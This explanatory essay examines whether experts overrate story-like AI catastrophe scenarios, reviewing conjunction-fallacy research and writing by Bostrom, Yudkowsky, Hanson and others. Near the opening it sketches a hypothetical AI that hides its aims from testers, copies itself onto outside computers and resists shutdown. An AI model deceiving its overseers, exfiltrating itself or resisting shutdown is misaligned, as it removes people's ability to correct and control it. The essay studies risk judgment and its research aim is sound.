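# Narrative coherence bias in expert judgments of AI catastrophe scenarios

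## What would it mean to favour catastrophe scenarios that make good stories?

Narrative coherence bias is the tendency to judge a described future more probable because its parts fit together and explain one another, regardless of the evidence that it will happen. Psychologists have studied related judgment errors since the 1970s. The bias is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers often present the dangers of advanced AI as scenarios, and some assign probabilities to them. The worst outcome they discuss is an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Anyone estimating the probability of such a catastrophe has no past cases to count, so they must rely partly on how believable each account seems.

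In one such account, a company trains an AI system that pursues aims of its own and hides them during testing. The system copies itself onto outside computers, and engineers discover the deception and try to shut the system down, but fail. In another, firms replace their staff with AI because their rivals are doing so. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of wages, and have less reason to listen to voters. People keep voting, shopping and complaining with less and less effect, until they can no longer regain any of their influence. Nobody plans this, and it doesn't happen on any particular date.

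The first account is a takeover scenario, in which AI systems deliberately seize control from humans. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the second, a gradual loss of control, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They contrast it with the usual picture of sudden loss of control or "a coordinated betrayal", and concede at the start that it "might sound implausible". It may sound that way because it is less probable, or only because it lacks a villain, a fight and an ending.

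### Scenarios, stories and details

A scenario is a described sequence of events leading to an outcome. The outcome is only the end state, which many different sequences could produce. "Humans permanently lose control of their future" is an outcome, and both accounts above are scenarios for it.

Story-likeness is the extent to which a scenario has identifiable actors with motives, linked causes, conflict, a turning point and an ending. *Polyscene* (2026), which treats scenario writing as a planning problem, borrows two conditions for a believable story from computer scientists who generate stories automatically: every character's action must serve one of that character's goals, and every event must connect causally with the rest. In *Biases Of Fiction*, the economist Robin Hanson draws a longer list from a writing teacher's advice. Compared with life, fiction has clearer motives, more open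 conflict and fewer coincidences, and its events follow from people's plans more than from chance or large social forces. The slow account of AI catastrophe has almost none of these features, because large social forces drive all of its events. A plotless scenario is one without clear actors, conflict or a turning point.

Narrative coherence is a narrower property. It is how well the parts of a scenario fit and explain one another, whatever the scenario's probability. A scenario can be coherent without having a plot. The scoring guide for story ideas in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) has separate scores for coherence, meaning the absence of contradictions that no story could resolve, and "tellability", meaning a conflict, question or stake that would make an audience want to listen.

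Vividness is how concrete, emotional and easy to picture a description is. It differs from detail, which is how much the description specifies. A few invented examples show that detail, coherence and vividness need not go together:

- "On 3 March 2031 an AI system that manages the port of Rotterdam cuts off the port's electricity in order to secure the port's electricity supply." This is detailed, but its parts contradict each other.
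- "As people hand more decisions to AI, they lose the skill to check them, so more mistakes get through." This is coherent, with no date, place or named actor.
- "Machines hunt the last survivors through burning cities." This is vivid, yet it leaves open who built the machines, when, and why they hunt.
- "Between 2030 and 2045 the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages falls from 50% to 5%, and spending on schools falls with it." This is detailed and coherent, and hardly anyone will picture it.

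Detail, coherence and imagery could each affect judgment differently, so an experiment that adds all three at once cannot show which of them changed the answers. In *Don't Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2011) argued that the feeling of confidence depends mostly on how coherent a story is and how easily it comes to mind, even when the evidence is thin. If so, a short, tidy account could persuade better than a long, well-documented one.

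### Two rules of probability

The conjunction rule is the law that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

The inequality holds because the probability of B given A is at most 1. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to humans permanently losing control to AI this century and, if that happens, a 40% chance that it begins with a system deceiving its testers. The scenario that includes the deception then has a probability of 2%. Every further detail multiplies that figure by another number no greater than 1. Judging "A and B" more probable than A or than B is the conjunction fallacy.

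The other rule runs from scenarios back to the outcome. If the scenarios exclude one another and between them cover every way the outcome could happen, its probability is their sum:

P(outcome) = P(scenario 1) + P(scenario 2) + … + P(all other ways)

The last term is the catch-all category, which covers every possibility that nobody has described. Omitting it makes the total too low unless the list is complete. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted that his own estimate was a lower bound because it rested on a particular set of premises, and a catastrophe could occur without all of them being true.

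The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) illustrates both rules with two examples in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. Seven independent events that each have a 90% chance will all happen only 48% of the time (0.9⁷). If each has a 10% chance instead, at least one will happen 52% of the time (1 − 0.9⁷). People tend to guess too high when every event must happen and too low when any one is enough. A plot is like the first example because it needs every step to happen, while human extinction is like the second because any of several routes could lead to it. Yudkowsky remarks that a list of alternatives makes an awkward prophecy.

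Both rules relate a scenario to the broader outcome that contains it, so they don't determine which of two rival scenarios is more likely. If the first decisive loss of control defines the route to catastrophe, the takeover account and the slow account are mutually exclusive, and a person can think takeover ten times as likely without breaking any law of probability. The conjunction fallacy and a preference for good stories are therefore different errors, although the same mental habit might produce both.

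### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) named this preference "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks*, a long survey of ways the world could end. In a single paragraph near the end, he supposes that films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic. He considers this plausible because much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction. Writers and studios choose plots that entertain, so people most often encounter entertaining futures, which come to seem familiar and "real".

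His example is a film in which humankind goes extinct suddenly, without warning, and no other civilization replaces it. That scenario might be much more probable than one in which human heroes beat back an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, but it would be no fun to watch, so studios don't film it. Viewers who have never seen such an ending may then dismiss it as too far-fetched to consider.

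Bostrom concludes from this that someone who believes the bias exists should raise their credence in boring hypotheses and lower it in dramatic ones. Among existential risks, they should shift probability toward those that are hard to fit into a narrative that sells. He adds that the total probability of existential risk should "possibly" rise. He does not explain why, but his example suggests a reason. The overrated film ends with humanity saved and the neglected one with humanity dead, so moving credence from the first scenario to the second raises the estimated risk of extinction. Elsewhere he observes that fiction about existential disasters seems to favour happy endings, with *Dr. Strangelove* and *On the Beach* as exceptions.

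Bostrom offered no experiment, and he called the evidence on biases in risk estimation ambiguous. Most of what he cited concerned people's views of themselves, such as drivers' belief that they are safer than average or sociologists' expectation that they will reach the top ten in their field. He warned against applying even firm findings of that sort to existential risk without care.

The argument has another limit. If studios select for drama, the familiarity of a dramatic scenario is poor evidence that it is likely, and a careful person should discount that familiarity. But dullness is not evidence for a scenario either, and most of the countless dull ways the world could end are very improbable. Discounting familiarity removes an undeserved advantage from dramatic scenarios, but it doesn't by itself show how large that advantage was.

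### What Yudkowsky and Hanson made of it

Yudkowsky cited good-story bias in his 2006 chapter and proposed a similar mechanism, which he called generalization from fictional evidence. Reporters who bring up the *Terminator* films in articles about AI treat the plot as something that has happened once and could happen again, even though they don't think the films are prophecies. The plot then serves as a starting point for judgment, as a historical case would.

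In his chapter, he also applied the conjunction rule to defence spending. He suggested that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological war started by China than for a defence against nanotechnological attack from any source, although the defence would protect against more threats. He gave no data for this case, but cited the security specialist Bruce Schneier, who had complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism while underfunding the emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

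The same chapter observes that reassurance can be a story too. "There is no need to worry, because a UN commission will develop the technology first, and will stop it from spreading until a defence is ready" is a chain of conditions, and the failure of any link could be fatal. A person who likes coherent stories may therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophe, rather than exaggerate it, if the most coherent story available is the one in which institutions cope.

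Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* recommends taking each detail of a scenario separately and asking how anyone knows it. If someone describes a descent into nanotechnological war in which China breaks a control agreement and an arms race follows, one question is why it would be China. Evidence that an arms race is likely doesn't support the other details, even though the storyteller presents them together. A forecaster should also compare the probability of the event happening for the stated reason with the probability of it happening for any reason.

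Hanson made the general case in a blog post, "Tell Your Anti-Story", which proposed finding the ways fiction regularly departs from reality and moving one's estimates of reality in the opposite direction. One difficulty is that people who have absorbed fiction may act on it, and to that extent events will resemble fiction. *Good-Story Bias*, a short wiki entry by steven0461, Crowley and colleagues that directs readers to Hanson's post, defines the bias as forecasters shaping their predictions to sound good as stories. Bostrom's version concerns what people find believable when they hear a prediction, and a field could suffer from either bias without the other.

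A later forum post, *Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future*, applied the idea to a real event. In the 2011 film *Contagion*, a virus kills 25–30% of the people it infects, often within two days, and society nearly collapses. By the post's figures, the pandemic that began in 2019 killed at most 1% of infected people under 70, usually after two weeks or more. The film's pandemic was more extreme than the real one, but this is one hand-picked film, and the comparison doesn't show whether epidemiologists before 2020 expected something closer to the film, which is the relevant question here. None of these early writers measured the bias in experts on any subject, including AI.

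### Overrating the story and underrating the rest

"Good-story bias" covers two claims that need separate evidence: that people overrate story-like scenarios, and that they underrate plotless ones. People can make one error without the other because there is a third possibility, that no catastrophe happens, and it usually has most of the probability. Someone who overrates story-like scenarios, for example, can be underrating the chance of no catastrophe while judging plotless scenarios correctly. The table gives invented figures for three people's estimates and for the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice.

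| | Story-like catastrophe | Plotless catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (invented) | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| Ana | 6% | 3% | 91% |
| Ben | 3% | 1% | 96% |
| Cleo | 5% | 1% | 94% |

Ana overrates the scenario that makes a good story and is right about the plotless one, so she is too worried overall. Ben is right about the first scenario but neglects the second, so he is not worried enough. Cleo's total is correct, but she would still spend most of her effort on the wrong half of the problem. Bostrom's correction assumes that people are like Cleo, and perhaps a little like Ben.

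Experiments on added detail bear mainly on Ana's error. An argument by the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1999) is more relevant to Ben's. In *A message from psychologists to economists*, Dawes argued that people fail to make proper use of probabilistic information when no story comes with it. He was writing about people in general, but if the claim holds for AI researchers, they might give too little weight to a scenario without a plot, even where the statistics support it.

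### Sudden dullness and gradual dullness

Bostrom's boring catastrophe is instantaneous, but the boring AI catastrophes that researchers now discuss are mostly slow. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, which are abrupt, large-scale events, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. More generally, an accumulative scenario is one in which many smaller AI-driven harms or losses of control add up to catastrophe without a single decisive event. If there is a trigger, as in Kasirzadeh's version, it is fatal because of the earlier damage.

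A sudden extinction lacks a plot because there is no time for one, whereas a gradual loss of control lacks one because nobody in particular drives it over the decades it takes. Evidence that people neglect sudden extinctions would therefore not show that they neglect gradual losses of control. Bostrom's survey includes a category of gradual endings, "whimpers", but he did not use them to illustrate the bias. Speed is also a poor guide to whether a scenario resembles a story, since an AI takeover that killed everyone in an afternoon would have a villain, though few other elements of a story.

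Experts may also give a scenario a low probability because of how they define catastrophe. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and not a combination of events that is bad in sum. A respondent who uses Ord's definition will give accumulative scenarios a probability near zero, even without any psychological bias.

Some people mark gradual scenarios down for lacking conflict. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios show society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is a claim about how societies behave, though it resembles a complaint about a weak plot. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and push back, and that the scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. Kulveit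 and colleagues' answer is that those who resist will lose out to those who do not, and that economic power will reshape the politics and culture on which resistance depends. Whoever is right, the missing conflict is a legitimate subject of debate, and a critic who raises it has not thereby shown a bias.

### Judging estimates when nobody knows the answer

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can check those forecasts by counting the wet days. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, and Bostrom notes that betting on extinction would be foolish because nobody would be around to collect. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that most empirical work on the relevant AI capabilities does not discuss probabilities. Stories may have the most influence under these conditions, since *Conviction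 Narrative Theory* proposes that people use narratives to imagine and choose between futures when they cannot assign probabilities to them.

If an expert gives a takeover scenario a 5% probability and an accumulative scenario 1%, the gap alone doesn't show that the expert favours scenarios that make good stories, because the estimates might be correct.

If someone gives 5% to "AI causes a catastrophe after deceiving its developers" and 3% to "AI causes a catastrophe", the answers are incoherent, and at least one is wrong whatever happens. This test also works across groups. In a 1982 study that *Burdensome Details* discusses, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a break in US–Soviet relations, and another estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break. The second group gave higher probabilities. No forecaster saw both questions,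 so none of them contradicted themselves, but two similar groups of experts should not, on average, rate the combination as more likely than the break alone.

Even so, a contradiction of this kind shows that the forecasters made an error, but not which estimate is wrong. They may have rated the detailed version too likely, as Ana did, or they may have rated the plain version too unlikely because they couldn't think of a reason for a break, which is closer to Ben's mistake. The test also can't detect Cleo's mistake, because her three numbers add up to 100% and are consistent with the rules of probability. To detect it, a researcher would have to keep the content of a scenario the same, change only how much it reads like a story, and see whether the estimates change.

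## Why can adding detail make a scenario seem more likely?

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems to find out when they break the conjunction rule. The forecasters who judged the likelihood of a Soviet invasion of Poland were among those tested.

They observe that people rarely work out a probability by listing the possibilities and adding them up. Instead, people make an easier judgment that influences their estimate. One such judgment is availability, or how readily examples come to mind. Another is representativeness, or how well an outcome matches the judge's mental picture of whatever would produce it. Neither has to obey the conjunction rule, because a detail can make examples easier to find, or the match closer, while reducing the number of cases that qualify.

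A word game shows how added detail can make something seem more likely. Students had a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "ing", and found 6.4 on average. Others looked for seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place and found only 2.9, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" also fits that description. Other groups guessed how many such words four pages of a novel would contain, and their median guesses were 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" in sixth place.

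### A detail that fits a stereotype

The best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman wrote the description to fit a feminist and not a bank teller. They asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

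"Linda is a feminist bank teller" can't be more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 89% of undergraduates without statistical training ranked the first statement as more probable, as did 90% of graduate and medical students who had taken some statistics and 85% of doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability. Another group had ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each class, and their average ranks correlated almost perfectly with the average probability ranks (0.98).

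Tversky and Kahneman then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make people see the rule. When 142 students saw only the two statements being compared, 85% still chose the feminist bank teller. Another group read an argument for each answer, and 65% were more convinced by the argument that Linda resembles a feminist than by the argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When offered an imaginary $10 prize, 56% bet on the longer statement. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better when they rated both statements on a scale, but 36% still made the error.

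The result also appears in a much larger recent sample. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a version of the experiment in which separate groups each rated the likelihood of one statement on a six-point scale. "Bank teller" averaged 2.43 and "feminist bank teller" 3.38, and a second wave of the survey gave nearly the same figures.

The error depends on the description of Linda. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the combination below its parts. Extra detail raises judged probability only if it connects with something else the judge is thinking about, which in Linda's case is a stereotype.

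### A detail that supplies a cause

The details in scenarios of the future usually connect with one another, rather than with a description of a person as in the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman treated this as a separate structure, in which one detail makes another more likely.

Their simplest example concerns a Mr F, picked at random from a health survey of adult men in British Columbia. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second answer. Nothing about Mr F suggests either age or illness, so that answer's appeal must come from the link between age and heart attacks. To test this, they gave 90 other students a version with two unrelated men, in which Mr F has had a heart attack and Mr G is over 55. The error rate fell to 29%.

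Part of that fall may occur simply because cutting the link also makes the combination much rarer. If, to use invented figures, 10% of men have had a heart attack and 80% of those are over 55, then 8% of men meet both conditions. If 30% of all men are over 55, the chance that Mr F has had a heart attack and that the unrelated Mr G is over 55 is only 3%. Someone with a rough idea of these chances could easily rank the 8% combination above the 10% chance of a heart attack by mistake, but would be less likely to do so with the 3% combination.

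Another problem added a motive to a killing. Mr P is a meek, secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and the police are investigating him. Students ranked several possible findings by likelihood. For some, the list included "Mr P killed one of his employees". For others, it said he killed the employee to stop him from talking to the police. This motive excludes killings from revenge or in self-defence, so adding it can only lower the probability. But 50% of the students given the motive ranked the killing above the possibility that Mr P was a drug addict, compared with 23% of those given no motive.

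From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that stating a motive raises the judged probability of an act when the motive explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and is not the first one that comes to mind. Because of the last condition, a stated motive may have less effect on a researcher who has spent years thinking about why an AI system might deceive its developers than on a general reader who has never thought of that motive. This is an inference from an experiment in which students ranked crimes, which did not compare experts with beginners.

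One of their causal problems has since failed to reproduce the error. In that problem, about a college runner named Peter, 48% of the original students thought it more probable that he would run a fast second half-mile and finish the mile in under four minutes than that he would do either. In *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, Ludwin-Peery (2020) gave the problem to two new samples of 100 people, and both rated the single event as more likely on average, as the rule requires. The heart-attack problem did produce errors in both samples.

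### The forecasters in Istanbul

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the probability of various events in 1983. Half considered a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half considered an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The students gave the second event higher estimates, even though it is narrower in both place and cause.

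That July they repeated the exercise with 115 people attending the Second International Congress on Forecasting in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One pair of questions concerned a complete suspension of US–Soviet diplomatic relations in 1983, with or without a Russian invasion of Poland, and another concerned a 30% fall in American oil consumption, with or without a dramatic rise in oil prices.

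| Outcome in 1983 | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Break in US–Soviet relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The figures are geometric means, a kind of average that a few very high answers can't dominate. All three differences were statistically significant. For the diplomatic break, forecasters gave the detailed version more than three times the probability of the plain one, and that ratio understates the inconsistency. If they believed that half of the ways relations could break down involved an invasion of Poland, the estimate for the break alone should have been twice the estimate for the combination. It was less than a third, so the ratio between the two averages would be off by a factor of almost seven.

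Both averages are tiny, though. People chose from nine options, starting with "less than 0.01%", 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, so the averages for the two versions are close to neighbouring options near the bottom of the scale. The experiment doesn't show that adding a cause can make forecasters expect an event they would otherwise consider a remote possibility. For catastrophic risks, a threefold difference between small probabilities can still matter a great deal, because the expected loss is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss.

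Each forecaster saw only one version, so Tversky and Kahneman called the result a "conjunction error" and reserved "fallacy" for people who compare both statements and still rank them wrongly. A comparison between groups can't show how many of the forecasters would have ranked the combination higher if they had seen both versions. The error would probably have been less common. In the Linda problem, people with advanced training made the error as often as beginners when they saw only one of the critical statements, but less often when they saw both.

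Tversky and Kahneman nevertheless thought that comparing separate groups reflected everyday reasoning more realistically. A physician, judge or political analyst usually considers one event at a time, without being prompted to compare it with a broader one. Readers of an AI scenario are in the same position if they read a story about a deceptive system but are never asked simply how likely loss of control is.

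The design also leaves open why the cause raised the estimates. The mention of Poland may have reminded people of a route to a break, or it may have made the break seem better explained. Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that people find it more natural to ask how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union invaded than to ask how likely both events are. The answer to the easier question is much higher, and people who know it is the wrong answer may still adjust too little from it. No group judged the invasion alone or an invasion with an unrelated event, so the Istanbul results don't show which of these explanations are right.

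The oil question suggests that adding a cause can make a scenario seem more likely even without a dramatic story. Adding a price rise as the reason for a fall in consumption raised the average estimate by about 60%, although a price rise has none of the actors or conflict of an invasion that ruptures relations between superpowers. The effect was smaller than for the Poland question. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that anyone asked about a large fall in oil consumption already thinks of prices, so stating the cause adds less. They did not attribute the difference to the lack of drama. If a cause is enough, a slow, plotless account of AI catastrophe could also seem more likely when its economic steps are spelled out.

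They took these results as a broader warning about scenarios. A lawyer who fills gaps in the evidence with guesses about motive may make a case more convincing by making it more coherent, although every guess lowers its probability. An analyst can do the same by adding plausible causes and typical consequences to a scenario. Scenario methods also favour an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This bias could affect judgments of AI takeover scenarios, which usually describe a plan that succeeds.

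### What makes the error less common

Tversky and Kahneman found that small changes to the health-survey problem prevented many errors. In the basic version, students estimated the percentage of men who had had a heart attack and the percentage who both were over 55 and had had one, and 65% made the error of giving a higher figure for the combination. Some students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Others answered about a survey of 100 men and gave numbers instead of percentages. The table shows the share of students who made the error in each version.

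| | Answers in percentages | Answers as numbers out of 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| No separate question about age | 65% | 25% |
| Men over 55 estimated first | 31% | 11% |

Their explanation was that counting encourages people to picture groups. Someone who imagines 100 men and picks out those who have had heart attacks can see that the older ones are part of that group. Percentages make this harder to picture. They also checked whether the students who made the error had misread the question as "what percentage of men over 55 have had a heart attack?" A new group answering that question averaged 59%, while those who had made the error gave 45% for the combination. The easier question may have raised the estimates of the students who made the error, but they had not simply answered it instead.

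These remedies worked on students who gave both estimates and so could notice that one group was part of the other. A forecaster who sees only one scenario cannot make that comparison, and a unique event such as a diplomatic break has no obvious group of cases to count.

### Did people misunderstand the question?

Critics have argued that many of these answers were sensible replies to a different question. *From is to ought, and back*, a paper on standards of good reasoning, lists the main suggestions for how people may have understood the question. When "bank teller" appears next to "bank teller and feminist", people may take it to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. They may read "and" as "or", or read "x and y" as "y, assuming x". Or they may not use "probable" in its mathematical sense.

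In a series of studies on the Linda problem, the psychologists Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that people gave "probability" non-mathematical meanings. Other contexts could lead people to the mathematical meaning and to answers that obeyed the conjunction rule more often. Hertwig and Gigerenzer objected to calling the original answers irrational, because working out what a speaker probably means is an intelligent way to deal with uncertainty. If an experimenter describes Linda's politics at length, a listener may reasonably assume that her politics matter to the answer.

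Tversky and Kahneman anticipated part of this in 1983, when they acknowledged that a more specific statement can contribute more to a conversation. "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%" is a more useful forecast than "between 3% and 12%", although it is less likely to come true. Similarly, someone asked what Linda is up to these days could sensibly say she is a feminist bank teller rather than just a bank teller. But they doubted that people asked to rank statements by probability were ranking them by usefulness.

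They also tested the alternative readings. When they reworded the shorter statement to make clear that it covered bank tellers whether or not they were feminists, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. In another study, about the tennis champion Björn Borg playing in a Wimbledon final, 72% rated "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" as more probable than "Borg will lose the first set". A separate group saw made-up sequences of won and lost sets and marked which statements each sequence satisfied. Almost all of them counted a match in which Borg lost the first set and later won as a case of "Borg will lose the first set", so they had understood that statement to include matches he went on to win.

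The test that was hardest for critics to dismiss used neither the word "and" nor the word "probable". A die with four green faces and two red ones was rolled 20 times, and players won $25 if the sequence they had chosen appeared on successive rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, which made the sequence look more typical of a mostly green die. Any run of rolls that contains the longer sequence also contains the shorter one, so the shorter is always the better bet. Among 125 students playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

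Financial incentives and consultation can nevertheless reduce these errors. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports new experiments on the Linda problem, in which people with a mild financial incentive made significantly fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman had found. The error rate fell dramatically when people could consult one another, especially in groups of three rather than two. The paper concludes that the fallacy may matter little for real economic decisions. That conclusion applies to expert forecasts only if someone in the group raises the broader question.

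The dispute also led to joint experiments. Gigerenzer had argued that people reason better about frequencies than about the probability of a single case. In 2001 Kahneman and Hertwig, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, asked people how many of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, and how many were "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig expected the error to disappear if the wording became "bank tellers and are feminists", which is hard to read as "or". Kahneman expected it to persist. His prediction held in two of three experiments for Linda, but in only one for a second character, James.

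In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 1,032 people, having registered their plans in advance. Each participant answered only one version of the question for each character. On average, participants estimated that 9.9 of 100 women like Linda were bank tellers, 18.8 were "bank tellers and feminists", and 19.6 were "bank tellers and are feminists". Asking for frequencies did not remove the error, and the clearer wording, "and are feminists", made no difference.

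The sketch of James, however, produced no error. It describes a man from a bohemian family who travelled to Asia to learn crafts, and people estimated that 18.4 of 100 men like him were Republicans and 15.2 were both Republicans and artists. Two sketches with the same plan gave opposite results, so an experimenter can't assume that a fitting detail will always raise the estimate.

*Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) reviews this literature and concludes that clarifying the question often reduces the error but rarely eliminates it. Misreading therefore explains some of the answers, probably more in the Linda problem than among the Istanbul forecasters. The forecasters chose percentages, which leaves less room for reading "probable" loosely. They also saw only one version, so a second could not have changed how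 they read it. Some may still have read the combination as "a break in relations, if Russia invades Poland".

### Representativeness, confirmation or noise

People who agree that the error is real still disagree about its cause. Tversky and Kahneman's account comes closest to explaining it as a preference for good stories. They wrote that representativeness "generally favors outcomes that make good stories or good hypotheses", and that an invasion followed by a diplomatic crisis is a better story than a crisis alone. Huang and colleagues note the criticism that this account is too vague to yield detailed predictions. Once researchers know which statement people judged more likely, they can usually say it was the more representative one, but to predict the result they need an independent measure of representativeness. Tversky and Kahneman had such a measure for Linda, because a separate group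 ranked resemblance, but not for the Istanbul scenarios.

Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, offered a more exact proposal. Evidence confirms a claim when it raises the claim's probability, whatever that probability was to begin with. One simple measure of the degree of confirmation is the difference:

P(claim given evidence) − P(claim)

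Suppose that Linda's description raises the chance that she is a feminist from 20% to 80%, while the chance that she owns an umbrella stays at 90%. If people confuse the degree of confirmation with probability, they will be drawn to "bank teller and feminist" but not to "bank teller who owns an umbrella", even though Linda is more likely to own an umbrella than to be a feminist. Crupi and colleagues still regard it as a fallacy to judge "bank teller and feminist" more likely than "bank teller". In their view, people respond to a real relation between evidence and claim, but not the one they were asked about.

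Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) tested this idea in four studies that separately varied how probable an added detail was and how strongly the evidence confirmed it. Most rival theories imply that errors become more common as the detail becomes more probable, but the results consistently favoured confirmation as the explanation. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) objects that the confirmed details were also the ones relevant to the conversation, so people may have been responding to relevance. Hertwig and Gigerenzer raised a similar objection to the Linda problem.

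The third account needs no preference for any kind of detail. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed that people's underlying probabilities are consistent, but that random error creeps in when they recall or report them. Suppose that 2% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 1.5% are feminist bank tellers. A person estimates both shares by recalling cases, and misclassifies one case in ten. Because nearly all the women are not bank tellers, nearly all the mistakes push the count up:

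Bank tellers: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%

Feminist bank tellers: 0.015 × 0.9 + 0.985 × 0.1 = 11.2%

The two averages are now so close that chance will often put a person's estimates in the wrong order. If combinations are harder to judge, and the person misclassifies 15% of cases when judging them, the average for feminist bank tellers rises to about 16% and the estimates will usually be in the wrong order. The same reasoning fits the heart-attack problem, where errors were more common when the true probabilities were close.

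On this account, random error inflates the estimate of any rare event, and inflates it more if the event is complicated. The estimate for a five-step catastrophe scenario would be inflated by the same amount whether the scenario was dramatic or had no plot.

Forecasts of the 2020 US presidential election suggest that people make such errors even without much of a story. Huang and colleagues asked 1,451 Americans for 78 probabilities each, covering combinations such as a Biden win in both Ohio and Missouri. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) reanalyzed the answers of 553 of these people and found that 58.5% of the judgments about combinations exceeded the same person's estimate for at least one part. Of those, 37% exceeded both parts. Tversky and Kahneman had warned that they designed their problems to provoke errors,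 so their percentages are a poor guide to how common the error is. The election questions covered the combinations systematically, which makes them a better guide, at least for members of the public making many quick judgments in a row.

Random error doesn't explain everything either. Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, tested the random-error account against a quantum account, which uses mathematics from quantum theory to model how considering one event changes a person's judgment of the next. A later version of the quantum account also includes random error, and in a comparison by Huang and Busemeyer, it described a very large set of probability judgments better than the random-error account did. They also found that people who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers made fewer errors.

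The effect may have more than one cause. Ludwin-Peery gave 200 students 13 problems and examined whether those who made large errors on one also made them on others. The problems fell into two loose clusters. One contained most of the problems in which a detail fits a stereotype or looks typical, including the Linda problem and sequences of random draws. The other contained problems whose parts support each other, such as one that pairs a stroke with old age and one that pairs an energy bill with the party likely to vote for it. Ludwin-Peery called the second kind "narratively bound" and suggested that some people are drawn to typical cases and others to coherent accounts.

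The interpretation came after the results, and one problem does not fit it. Students also watched the start of short animations and judged whether a cannonball would hit a sphere and the sphere would then land on grass. Errors on this causal sequence were unrelated to errors on the other causal problems. Even so, the study gives a reason not to treat the Linda problem as evidence about scenarios. AI scenarios are mostly chains of causes, and a person who avoids the error on the Linda problem may still find such a chain too convincing.

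### Experts on their own subject

The Istanbul participants were experts in forecasting, but Tversky and Kahneman do not report how many of them knew much about Soviet policy or the oil market. The evidence on people judging events in their own field comes mainly from medicine.

Tversky and Kahneman gave five clinical problems to 103 practising internists in and around Boston. In one, a woman of 55 has a blood clot in the lung after gallbladder surgery, and the physician ranks possible symptoms by how likely she is to have them. Shortness of breath is typical in such patients, but partial paralysis is very unusual. Across the five problems, an average of 91% of physicians ranked a combination like "shortness of breath and partial paralysis" above the unusual symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians asked how they had read the single symptom, 60 confirmed they had assumed the patient could have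 others too, so they had not read it as "paralysis without shortness of breath". When the researchers confronted another group of physicians with their errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers. *Assessment of cognitive biases and biostatistics knowledge of medical residents*, a later survey of doctors in training, found that 68.6% made the same error on a clinical problem.

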